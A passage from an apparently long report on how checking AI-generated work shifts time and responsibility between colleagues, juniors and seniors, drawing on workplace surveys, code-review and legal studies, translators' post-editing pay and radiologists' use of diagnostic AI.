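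Foxit's results are even more sensitive to error. By their own estimates, the executives save a net 16 minutes a week and the other users lose 14. Each figure is a small difference between two remembered totals of about four hours, so an error of 10% in either total could reverse it. The survey suggests that many people feel they spend about as long checking as they save, but it doesn't show whether they gain or lose time.

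The companies' commercial interests affect which questions they ask and which answers they publicise. Glean's software gives AI tools access to a company's internal information, and the largest item in its botsitting total is time spent supplying that information by hand. BetterUp recommends that employers invest in coaching as well as AI. These interests don't make the answers false. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards senior people, frequent AI users and the technology sector. They also found that people who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent a larger share of their AI time on botsitting (40%) than people who reported little or no gain in either (33%). Spending a long time on checking may therefore be a sign that someone is using the tools well.

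Independent researchers who rely on self-reports face a similar difficulty, because people must compare the work they did with work they never did. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), for example, includes a questionnaire that asked 13 climate scientists to estimate from experience how many hours their contribution would have taken without AI, and then to choose a speedup ranging from "slower than traditional methods" to more than ten times faster. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved since early trials of this kind, but self-reports still depend on memories that are no more reliable. Drafters also cannot report the hours that their recipients lose, because they usually don't see them.

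### Work that moves to a colleague

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw how this work reaches people at a US technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed in person two days a week, followed the company's internal communication channels and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, in an interview for the university, that they had started with no fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds or removes work.

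*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ye and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that at a company that offered employees AI subscriptions but did not require their use, product managers and designers began writing code and researchers took on engineering tasks. As a result, engineers spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding their colleagues' AI-assisted work. They coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it) and finished incomplete pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

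Formal code review leaves a record of who read a change and what they asked for. But much of the help that Ye and Ranganathan describe was given in Slack messages or quick conversations at an engineer's desk. The company's records would list the new feature under the designer's name, without the twenty minutes the engineer spent helping at the desk. Unlike the analyst with the lease summary, the engineer may have no formal responsibility for the work.

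Ye and Ranganathan did not time the engineers, though one engineer concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more." Their research is still in progress, covers one company, and has no comparison group. Not all of the engineers' extra work is a loss. Without AI, an engineer might have written the designer's feature from scratch, which could have taken longer than repairing a half-working version. Or perhaps nobody would have built it, and the company now has a feature it lacked. The study is good evidence that engineers took on new repair work, but it does not establish how many hours the company gained or lost.

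Microsoft employees described the same transfer from the recipient's side. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 of them and surveyed 1,534 about what makes a great co-worker. An open survey question asked about good and bad professional practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches the respondent. Of the people who gave usable answers (about 990, judging by the reported percentages), 630 (63.6%) expected the sender to read and verify the work before passing it on.

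A smaller group, 187 people (18.9%), described what happens when the sender does not check AI output. Recipients had to verify claims, cut unnecessary length, or redo work that they could have asked AI to do themselves. One complained of having to do "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another found it insulting to ask a colleague a question after already asking AI, only to get an AI answer back. The 18.9% counts only people who raised the problem unprompted, so the share who would have agreed with it is probably higher. It does not measure how often such work arrives.

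Only 14 people (1.4%) mentioned labels asking the reader to verify AI-generated content. One of them felt that colleagues who attached such labels were "subcontracting the work to ME". That is too few answers to show how common the labels are, but the complaint is understandable, because such a label leaves the recipient knowing that checking remains to be done but not where to start. More people, 48 (4.8%), wanted senders to say what they had checked and what was still uncertain, which would save time. The analyst with the lease summary could spend the afternoon on the penalty clause if a colleague had said that every date was already compared with the amendments.

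Senders may have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who did disclose it lost others' trust and seemed less competent. Recipients who get no explanation look for clues in the text. In the Microsoft survey, 149 people (15.0%) described doing this, and about half of them treated stock phrases and formatting as signs that nobody had reviewed the work. Style doesn't reliably show whether anyone has checked the facts, and one respondent objected that a polished but unverified draft shifts the work of catching errors to the reader "without the warning that it's needed".

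A bad draft can also make later work from the same person slower to check. One Microsoft employee expected to be "on guard for any future work from that person". In BetterUp's survey, 42% of people who had received workslop considered the sender less trustworthy afterwards. Closer checking may be sensible, but estimates of time per case leave it out because the extra minutes are spent on later documents, which may contain nothing wrong.

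The Microsoft results come from one large technology company and record what people expect of each other, which may differ from what they do. Employees with strong views were probably more likely to answer. But Microsoft sells AI tools and has no obvious commercial reason to publicise complaints about their effects on colleagues. The complaint is also older than AI. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research from the 1990s on workplace software that helped one person by giving work to another who got no benefit from it.

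### From 80/20 to 20/80

Drawing on an industry panel they held for business students, Tate and Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington, say that most of the work on a report or prototype has shifted from its creator to its reviewer. The creator used to supply about 80% of the total time and effort and the reviewer 20%. Now the creator supplies less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting.

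These shares do not by themselves show that reviewers work longer. Suppose a report used to take its creator eight hours and its reviewer two. If AI cuts the creator's time to half an hour and the reviewer still takes two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%, while the total falls from ten hours to two and a half. The panel's account of hours spent rewriting suggests that this is too optimistic. If the reviewer instead needs eight hours, the total is eight and a half hours, still less than before, but the reviewer's time has quadrupled.

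An organisation can therefore save time on every report while overloading the people who review them. The overload gets worse if creators use the time they save to produce more reports, and Tate and Yang say that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". Their percentages are panellists' impressions, and nobody measured the actual hours. They are most useful as a reminder to ask about hours as well as shares, and about how many reports each reviewer receives.

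### Where total time fell

Some studies have found that AI saves time even when at least part of the checking is counted. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) examined Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software, across many industries. Workers who used it spent half an hour less each week reading email and completed documents 12% faster. Across everyone with access, including people who used it little, email reading fell by 12 minutes a week, or 7%. They replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster, so they do not seem to have saved time by ignoring messages.

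These results include the checking that users did in the email or document itself. They are less informative about checking by other people, and most of the workers' colleagues did not have Copilot. The tasks may also make a time saving more likely, because someone who doubts an email summary can open the email, whereas the colleague in the consulting example had to find sources missing from the draft.

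*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to counting the recipient's time. It measured how long Word documents took to complete. The time fell most when the worker with Copilot was the main editor and at least one colleague also contributed. These documents took 12 days on average, and Copilot shortened this by more than three days, or 25%. If colleagues had needed much longer to check and repair the AI-assisted parts, the documents should have taken longer to finish. But a document can be finished in fewer days even if a colleague spends more hours on it. The estimates are also imprecise, and for documents in general the researchers could not rule out that Copilot made no difference.

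Some surveys that emphasise rework still show a net saving. In Workday's survey, people lost 37% of the time they saved with AI to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output, and kept the rest. In BetterUp's most recent survey, 84% of leaders said AI saved them an average of 6.5 hours a week, though leaders are also well placed to pass unfinished work to someone else.

The broadest evidence concerns total working time, which includes hours spent on other people's output as well as one's own. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the week before the survey reported working 3.8% less on average, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. About half saw almost no change, some reported reductions of more than 20%, and a small group reported working longer, which the paper attributes to learning to use AI, prompting, and difficulties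 in coordinating with others.

A fall in total hours is stronger evidence that AI saves time than a fall in drafting time, because a user who saved two hours on a draft and spent two repairing a colleague's would report no change. The paper gives a reduction of 1.4% across the whole workforce, including people who did not use AI. This matches a 3.8% reduction among users if a little over a third of workers use AI and everyone else's hours stay the same. The 1.4% figure therefore probably leaves out time that non-users spent repairing colleagues' AI drafts.

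## How is checking divided between junior and senior professionals?

When AI shifts work from drafting to reviewing, it often shifts work from junior to senior staff too. In many offices, a junior used to write the first draft and a senior reviewed it. Juniors had more time and cost less per hour, and they had to read a lease to summarise it, so drafting also served as an unscheduled first check. A junior who hands over an AI summary may not have read the lease, in which case it goes unread unless someone reads it separately.

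Firms now divide the work in three main ways.

| Arrangement | Who has the time | Who has the judgement | Who bears the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors check, seniors sign | Juniors, if their employer counts the hours | Mostly seniors, who may see only what juniors pass on | The senior who signs |
| Juniors generate, seniors check | Juniors, though seniors need it | Seniors | In law, the senior; in software, usually the author |
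| Seniors use AI directly | Nobody has much to spare | The senior | The senior alone |

Two of these can apply to the same document when the senior assumes the junior has checked it and the junior assumes the senior will.

### Juniors check, seniors sign

Lawyers have formal rules for checking AI output. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), anyone who files a document prepared with AI in New York's courts must "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes. Their signature certifies the review. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI requires lawyers to verify output with effort proportional to the task, but allows them to "draw on the expertise of others". This seems to let a partner have an associate look up the cited cases.

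Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 of lawyers' professional conduct rules, partners and supervising lawyers are responsible for seeing that subordinates meet their professional obligations. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a supervisor risks breaching this duty by letting subordinates use generative AI without measures to ensure that they understand the risk of fabrication and verify the output. The partner therefore remains responsible for a check delegated to an associate, perhaps without knowing which cases the associate opened.

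Many lawyers doubt that juniors can do this check well. LexisNexis, which sells legal research services including an AI tool, surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* reports that 69% were worried that new lawyers lack verification and source-checking skills, and 72% were concerned that juniors using AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argument. Only 2% believed AI strengthens juniors' learning. Bhavisa Patel, director of legal technology at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told LexisNexis that new lawyers "won't yet have the experience to know when an output is wrong".

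These percentages measure lawyers' opinions and don't come from a test of how well juniors find known errors in a draft. LexisNexis gives no earlier figure to show whether lawyers thought better of juniors before AI. The company also has a commercial interest in this concern because it presents its own tool, which links answers to legal sources, as part of the remedy. But juniors seem to share some of the concern, as 51% worried about becoming too reliant on AI, compared with 45% of legal leaders.

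Juniors also have time to check only if their firm values the hours they spend on it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation* reports that, in the same survey, 54% of associates emphasised billable hours as a measure of performance, against 38% of law firm leaders. An associate who spends an hour confirming that eleven citations are real has nothing new to show the client, who may object to paying for that hour.

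Junior consultants tend to suggest safeguards that depend on individual care. In July and August 2023, Kellogg, a professor at MIT Sloan, and colleagues interviewed 78 consultants with one to two years' experience who had just used GPT-4 on a business problem for a fictional clothing retailer. The researchers asked them what problems generative AI might create with their managers and how to deal with those problems.

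According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, junior professionals suggested training users to validate results and using AI to improve human-written material instead of creating it from scratch. Experts in generative AI would be more inclined to choose tools that link to their sources and to restrict AI to tasks where "error risks are acceptable". The experts' measures reduce the amount of checking or make it easier, whereas the juniors' measures work only if every user is careful every time.

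Kellogg and colleagues attribute the juniors' answers to a shallow understanding of the technology. The answers may also reflect the juniors' position, since second-year consultants do not choose the firm's software or decide which projects may use it. Drafting an analysis before using AI is also reasonable, because a person who has done so can more easily notice what the AI's version leaves out.

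Bankers had trouble checking their tools even before generative AI. Anthony (2018), in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, argues that such tools increasingly build in assumptions that workers once made themselves. For example, an analyst who values a company by hand has to choose a growth rate, but one who reads the value off a screen may not realise there was a choice.

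Anthony spent two years observing an investment bank and compared how different groups validated output that they could not test against a theory or a physical result. Bankers have little evidence comparable to the standing bridge that supports an engineer's calculations. Anthony also proposes that status can affect whether people try to understand a tool's assumptions. If so, a junior's check may depend on who introduced the tool as well as on what the junior knows. In another group that Anthony studied, the way people used a technology changed when colleagues left, so a group may become less able to check a tool when the person who understood it leaves.

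### Juniors generate, seniors check

In software companies, an engineer who wants to change shared code normally needs a colleague to review the change first. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more. Some interviewees used to decide how closely to read a change partly by its author's seniority, expertise and past work. They could no longer do so because they didn't know how much of the thinking the author had done. One said that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

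Of the survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI and answered the question, 49% said they now more often met code authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. Only about 9% of the developers the researchers emailed took part, and people frustrated with reviewing were probably more likely to reply.

Reviewers still judge code partly by its author's rank. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated the same code as somewhat lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed its author was junior. Telling them that the author had used AI had no such effect. The lower ratings did not come with more comments. If reviewers favor senior engineers' code in ordinary work too, they may be more likely to miss errors in AI-written code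 that seniors submit.

Software developers tend to hold the author of a code change responsible for it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of 978 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, found wide support for the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code". Some teams require authors to review their own changes before asking a colleague. But authors cannot take much responsibility for changes they cannot explain. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had tried to coach an author's AI tool through review comments, and concluded that this left "zero responsibility on the authors".

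After several outages, Amazon reportedly planned in March 2026 to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on an internal email about the plan from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's retail technology. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

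The rule's existence is therefore disputed. Amazon's cloud division did confirm a weaker measure after a separate report about outages there. The Stack quotes its statement about "mandatory peer review for production access" and notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. The reviewer's experience matters in a case like the outdated wiki. A second junior who read the same page would probably have accepted the same advice, while someone who had worked on the system for years might have known that it had changed since the page was written.

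Such a rule also needs enough senior people with time to check. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026, but does not say how many of them reviewed code.

Law firms have run into the same shortage. In Canadian Lawyer's *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* (2026), Erin Cowling, who runs a network of freelance lawyers, describes small firms that now use AI for timelines and first drafts of claims, work they used to assign to new lawyers. Associates work faster, but a partner still has to review their work. Matthew Peters, a partner at McCarthy Tétrault, recently saw a review that would have taken six hours completed in one.

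The partner's share of the work is harder to shorten. Allison Speigel, a litigator, told the magazine that even when an AI summary is "totally correct" she still wants to go to the documents, because a few words can change a case. The article is an opinion piece that quotes four lawyers, three of them panellists at a conference it promotes. It explains how partners become a bottleneck but gives no figures for how long work waits for them.

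### Seniors use AI directly

Some firms may conclude that they no longer need juniors. According to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, a 2025 report on the legal market found that firms had slowed associate hiring or cut their summer programmes. Clifford Chance, a large international firm, cited its use of AI when it announced job cuts. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that if the profession moves to partners working with AI agents, newcomers will find it very hard to enter.

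Checking benefits when senior professionals run the AI tool themselves, because they have the most judgement. Feng, Yun and Wang studied ten senior and ten junior software engineers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026). On code they knew well, the seniors gave AI small, detailed tasks and insisted on changes short enough to review. On unfamiliar code, some asked questions whose answers could not easily mislead them, such as which path the program takes through the code. Earlier studies summarised in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) also found that experts inspected data and checked assumptions more deeply than novices, although some of the evidence suggests that AI can make experts' performance worse.

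A senior who uses AI in place of a junior loses a second reader. When an associate drafted and a partner reviewed, two people read the lease, and the associate might have asked about a clause the partner would have overlooked. A partner who prompts the tool, checks the draft and signs the letter relies entirely on their own attention, and partners usually have the least time. Seniors can also lose skills they stop using, as Bainbridge observed of control room operators.

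### Do juniors use AI only where they can check it?

All three arrangements assume that juniors have less judgement than seniors, but juniors may know the limits of their judgement and act on them. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that most decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. Deadlines and task difficulty mattered less. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". They used AI for page layouts, simple data operations and automated tests, but made decisions about a system's overall design or a client's business rules themselves.

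Two of them described breaking this rule. One used AI to connect a program to Google Maps without knowing the subject, had a colleague review the code, and still felt uneasy. Another had AI write a business rule for a financial project before understanding it properly. The client spotted the mistake, and the team had to reverse what the software had done.

Bastos and Ribeiro found in their interviews that limited knowledge made people avoid AI, because a mistake would have worse consequences for them. They contrast this with two earlier studies, of students and young developers, which treated limited knowledge as a weakness that leads newcomers to accept wrong answers.

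Feng and colleagues found both patterns when they watched juniors work. Ten engineers with at most a year of full-time experience had 30 minutes to find bugs in an unfamiliar web application using the AI coding tool Cursor. When they talked about code they already knew, they described much the same rule as the Brazilian developers. In unfamiliar code, one trusted the tool more than themselves, and another compared working with AI agents to "free-falling". Others were more cautious and refused to read large changes. One stopped the tool when it "started spiraling" and found that the fix was only three lines long. Another objected to a harmless edit, so caution did not always lead to better judgement.

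The two studies are easier to reconcile if the rule describes what juniors do when they can choose. An engineer who has to repair unfamiliar code in half an hour cannot keep to tasks they already understand. Several of Feng's participants said they would not have used AI if they had had much more time. Three of the Brazilian developers, including the one whose business rule failed, worked for companies that already set deadlines on the assumption that developers would use AI.

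Interviews also record what people believe about themselves. Nearly all of the Brazilian developers said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them. To keep AI away from business rules they don't understand, people first have to recognise that they don't understand them. The juniors in Feng's study were fixing an invented application and had no client to answer to, so they may have been less careful than they are at work. The studies had 13 and ten participants, too few to show how common each kind of behaviour is.

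### The missing junior loop

If seniors learned to check by doing the work that AI now does, today's juniors may never learn. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the missing junior loop. They treat expertise as a stock that grows with learning and shrinks without it:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

S is a person's stock of expertise, E is time spent in education, W is time spent doing routine work, and P is time spent on simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the practice resembles real work. The number γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much theory matters relative to practice. δ is the rate at which people learn, and d is the rate at which expertise fades.

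Because the formula multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. Suppose γ is 0.3, a value chosen here to illustrate a trade that people learn mostly by doing. Halving routine work, with no simulated practice, then cuts new learning by about 38%, and eventually cuts the stock of expertise by the same proportion. If routine work and simulated practice both fall to zero, new learning stops however long people study. Simulated practice can make up for lost routine work, but if σ is 0.5, each lost hour takes two hours of simulation to replace.

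Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will cut routine human work because each firm saves money by doing so, even though this later leaves too few people who can verify what the machines produce. They also say that juniors who work beside an expert learn which details the expert looks at and which ones the expert ignores.

Paul Saunders, a partner at the Canadian law firm Stewart McKelvey, learned how contracts work by going through leases line by line. A junior can now upload hundreds of leases and receive a summary, Saunders told Canadian Lawyer. Guggenberger similarly told Axios that junior legal work has always served two purposes, billing and training. A firm that automates the work to save on billing may not notice that it has also cut training.

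Some of what the model predicts has begun to happen. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray cites research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed occupations fell by around 16%. Bastos and Ribeiro caution that hiring of new software developers was already shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. A fall in hiring means that fewer juniors are learning, but it doesn't measure how much each one learns.

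Code reviews may also teach less than they used to. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that their review conversations with authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed. Half agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a "pass through" who relayed comments to the author's AI tool. Respondents were more evenly divided on whether reviews had become less useful for understanding the company's code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), so reviews seem to have kept some of their value to reviewers.

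Juniors also ask seniors different questions now. In 12 of the 13 interviews by Bastos and Ribeiro, juniors no longer asked how to write something, because AI answers that, and still asked about business rules, conventions and design. These questions are better and waste less of a senior's time. But the basic questions used to reveal what a junior did not understand, and Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to seek out those gaps.

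### Can checking be taught on its own?

The model's answer to this question is built into its assumptions. Time spent checking AI output does not add to expertise in its formula, so a junior who verifies lease summaries all year learns nothing from it. This assumption seems too strong, because someone who compares two hundred summaries with the original leases must learn something about leases.

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to provide realistic, personalised practice that could work better than both formal teaching and the experience a job happens to offer. A simulator can show a trainee fifty leases with unusual exit terms in a month, while ordinary work might supply two in a year. Alessandro Galtieri, deputy general counsel at Colt Technology Services, told LexisNexis that the drafting juniors will lose is often "just drudgery". In the survey, 52% of lawyers supported exercises in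 which juniors check AI output against authoritative sources, but their support does not show that the exercises work.

Bastos and Ribeiro recommend teaching checking when new staff join, because the good habits they found in interviews did not depend on length of service. For example, an intern with four months' experience and a developer with a year's both refused to rely on things they did not understand. But the intern was the only participant who did not use AI at work, so the example is weak evidence of how well a beginner can check AI output.

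The division depends largely on the kind of error. A trainee can learn within days to open a cited case, confirm that it exists and compare it with the claim. Learning to notice that a lease omits something takes longer, because the trainee has to know what leases usually contain. Drafting builds that knowledge, partly because a senior's corrections show the junior what was missing. A junior who overlooks an omission in AI output usually gets no correction, because nobody else noticed it either. Exercises with known errors provide the missing feedback, but someone has to prepare them and discuss the results, probably a senior who is already short of time. Saunders wants firms to reward this coaching through pay instead of treating it as "invisible labour".

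A trial could settle much of the disagreement. It would need several firms, because a single firm has few trainees. Each firm would randomly assign new staff either to draft lease summaries by hand or to spend the same hours checking AI summaries, with equal feedback from seniors. After a year, everyone would check the same unfamiliar files, in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers would record how many errors each person found, how many correct statements they marked as errors, and how long they took.

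The files would need to include omissions and misleading emphasis as well as invented references, because both groups would probably catch the invented references. If the checkers found as many omissions as the drafters did, firms could safely replace much of the old routine work with training in verification. If they matched the drafters on invented references but missed more omissions, Saunders would have good reason to want juniors to keep reading leases line by line. Partners build this skill over a decade, so a year is a short trial, and the researchers would have to test the same people again once some had begun to sign other people's work.

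## What does the longer experience of translators and radiologists show?

Translators and radiologists were checking machine output before chatbots existed. Translators correct machine-translated text, and their experience mainly shows how this work can affect their pay and professional standing. Radiologists compare a program's reading of a scan with their own, and researchers who watched them saw how easily a professional can open the program's reading without using it.

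### Light and full post-editing

Translators call the correction of machine-translated text post-editing. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, cites data from the software company Memsource indicating that post-editing was the dominant translation method as early as 2020.

The International Organization for Standardization sets requirements for this work in ISO 18587, which distinguishes two levels (ISO, 2017). Full post-editing aims at a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims at one that is "merely comprehensible". In a boiler manual, either kind of post-editor would restore a missing "not" in a safety warning, but only a full post-editor would rewrite a clumsy sentence. The standard's requirements cover only full post-editing, and an annex describes the light kind.

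Light post-editing saves more time on correcting than on checking. The EU's Translation Centre asked freelancers to verify "each and every segment" (usually a sentence) of the text, according to *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union*, an article from the translation trade news site Slator. Light post-editors could ignore style, but they still had to read everything.

ISO's standard for human translation includes revision, in which a second person compares the translation with the source. Terribile points out that ISO's 2017 standard for post-editing machine translation does not make revision a key step, although it expects quality comparable to human translation. A post-edited text can therefore be delivered after only one person has checked it.

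The standard is changing. The German standards institute DIN (2026) published a draft in September that lists revision among the production steps, refers to "non-human translation output" in its title and has an annex on generative AI. In *ISO 18587*, an article for a British trade body, Crossley explains that the new version keeps both levels and lets the customer's specifications guide the choice between them.

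### How agencies set the discount

Most post-editing reaches freelancers through agencies, which usually pay by the word. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) collected usable answers from 176 freelancers in Belgium in summer 2024. The agencies' average word rate for post-editing was about 40% below their rate for translation. Of the 81 people who named the best way to charge for post-editing, 59 chose an hourly rate. But when respondents described how agencies paid, they mentioned source-word rates 63 times and hourly rates nine times.

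A percentage discount for post-editing is based on a guess about how much faster it is than translating. A translator whose word rate falls by 40% has to work about 1.67 times as fast to earn the same per hour. The EU's Translation Centre expected a contractor to translate up to 10 pages a day, fully post-edit up to 15, or lightly post-edit up to 20. If those figures are realistic, a discount of a third for full post-editing, or a half for light, would leave the translator's daily income unchanged.

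The guess can be badly wrong. Suppose an agency pays €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, close to the Belgian averages, and has a 10,000-word job. Terribile cites a study of banking and finance texts in which translators working from German into French averaged 585 words an hour when translating and 934 when post-editing. From German into Italian, the averages were 453 and 495.

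| | German to French | German to Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Translating 10,000 words | 17.1 hours for €1,000, or €58.50 an hour | 22.1 hours for €1,000, or €45.30 an hour |
| Post-editing 10,000 words | 10.7 hours for €600, or €56.04 an hour | 20.2 hours for €600, or €29.70 an hour |
| Discount that would keep hourly pay the same | 37% | 8% |

The translator into French earns about 4% less per hour but gains more than six hours for other work. The translator into Italian loses €400 and saves less than two hours, so hourly pay falls by a third. The example combines Belgian rates with speeds from a different study, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate anyone's income.

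Two translators in Slator's article describe different outcomes from similar discounts. Lieven Malaise gave discounts of 30% to 40% and still earned €35 an hour. Thomas Johansson, who had worked on EU translations for three years, said that post-editing jobs came with a 30% discount and that his hourly income was often about 40% of what it should have been. If Johansson was comparing this with his income from ordinary translation, post-editing must have taken him about 75% longer per word.

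Some agencies base pay on edit distance instead. This is the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the machine's version into the final one, as a share of the text's length. Terribile tested whether edit distance reflects the time needed, using two and a half years of records from the agency TranslateMedia that covered 879 linguists and 11 language pairs. The linguists translated about 66 million words themselves and post-edited almost 24 million. Post-editing was usually but not always faster than translation, and edit distance did not correlate strongly with speed.

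Edit distance doesn't measure the work of a check that finds nothing wrong. A post-editor may spend ten minutes confirming that the machine translation used the right legal term, and the edit distance for that sentence is still zero. It also wouldn't measure the work of the analyst who confirmed thirty-seven correct statements about a lease. TranslateMedia's speed records left out some work too, because the software deleted any period of more than two minutes without activity. This removed coffee breaks, but also longer spells of research and time spent reading the client's instructions.

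A word rate makes checking expensive for the translator too. At the French speed in the example, spending ten minutes on a doubtful term costs the translator about €9 in lost earnings. Hourly pay removes this cost only if the translator controls the pace. Another translator in Slator's article, Gerard de Noord, said that when a client dictates the number of units per hour, "you're being paid per unit".

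### Effort, wording and credit

Of the 52 Belgian freelancers who post-edited for agencies, 21% were satisfied with their income from it. Translation income satisfied 33% of those who translated for agencies and 67% of those who translated for direct clients. Post-editors complained that agencies would not negotiate, that some agencies expected them to correct certain segments for free, and that they received poor machine output without warning or a better rate. They also said agencies wrongly assumed that post-editing was always quicker or easier than translation.

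But translators can misjudge the effort. In *Perception vs. reality*, a study of an older generation of machine translation, 20 experienced media professionals felt that post-editing was slower than translating in every language pair. When the researchers timed them, post-editing was faster in two of the four directions, though only marginally in one. The software developers in the randomised trial mentioned earlier made the opposite mistake. The Belgian complaints are good evidence that people feel underpaid but weaker evidence of how long the work takes.

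The machine's wording also influences the person correcting it. Post-editors given a passable sentence ask whether it is wrong enough to change, while translators starting from scratch ask how best to express the meaning. Researchers call the traces of machine wording that survive in the finished text "post-editese". Working conditions also discourage rewriting. Under the 2017 standard, post-editors should use as much of the machine's output as possible, and those paid by the word earn less per hour if they rewrite acceptable sentences. Some Belgian freelancers refused post-editing because they found it boring or uncreative. Others consulted machine translation for inspiration but rewrote so much that they did not consider their work post-editing.

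The discount also gives translators a reason not to tell clients when they use machine translation. In the Belgian survey, 39% said they had, at least on rare occasions, used it without telling the client and charged the full translation rate. 60% said they had never done so, but several of them commented that they sometimes used machine output.

Post-editors can lose public credit as well as income. Slator's *Should Linguists Be Credited for Book Post-Editing* reports that Danish associations issued guidelines saying that people who edit AI translations should not be listed as translators anywhere in a book or its metadata. The Danish Agency for Culture and Palaces agreed, and said that the law on payments for library loans does not cover post-editing. Denmark pays translators when libraries lend their books, so someone who post-edits a whole novel would receive neither a translator's credit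 nor these payments.

### Which radiologists questioned the AI

Radiologists' pay and standing have held up better, and research on radiologists is mostly about their judgement. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months studying 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. They observed more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. One department looked for lung cancer, another looked for breast cancer, and the third assessed children's bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child with growth hormone.

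Each department had an AI tool that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests but gave no reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI's result. In most cases the two differed, which made the radiologists less certain.

Only the chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly investigated these differences. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Dr. T examined three marks on spots that the initial reading had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Dr. F recognised two unexpected marks as parts of bones that can resemble a nodule, a small growth in the lung. Chest radiologists felt more confident after this work, even when they overruled the tool. When the software failed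 one afternoon, a colleague set the case aside to wait for it, then reluctantly wrote the report without it.

Breast radiologists mostly glanced at the AI tool's marks and dismissed them. They saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent an average of less than three minutes on each. The tool marked many harmless spots, and one radiologist said, "It isn't helping anybody." They also kept to their own view when an area the tool had not marked worried them.

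The radiologists assessing bone age did try to make sense of the differences. They usually compared an X-ray of the child's hand with textbook images, one for each year of age, but the tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months. They could not tell how it reached such a precise figure or which bones it had used. They looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, learned nothing new, and rarely changed their minds. Software could have highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

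All three departments were positive about adopting AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so neither attitude nor seniority explains the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible causes: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other material they could examine. A chest scan is a long series of images that a radiologist can view from several angles, while a bone-age case has one X-ray. The chest radiologists also believed that the tool saw things they missed. But their workload was heavy too, so time pressure alone cannot explain the pattern. Because the three departments differed in several ways at once, comparing them cannot show which cause mattered most.

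Lebovitz and colleagues argue that looking at a result without relating it to one's own judgement is essentially automation, even though a human is formally involved. This seems right for someone who accepts the result blindly. But in most of the breast and bone-age cases they describe, the radiologist spent a few seconds or minutes opening the AI result, then ignored it and kept the original diagnosis. An audit that counted how often radiologists opened the AI results would still have shown all three departments using the tool.

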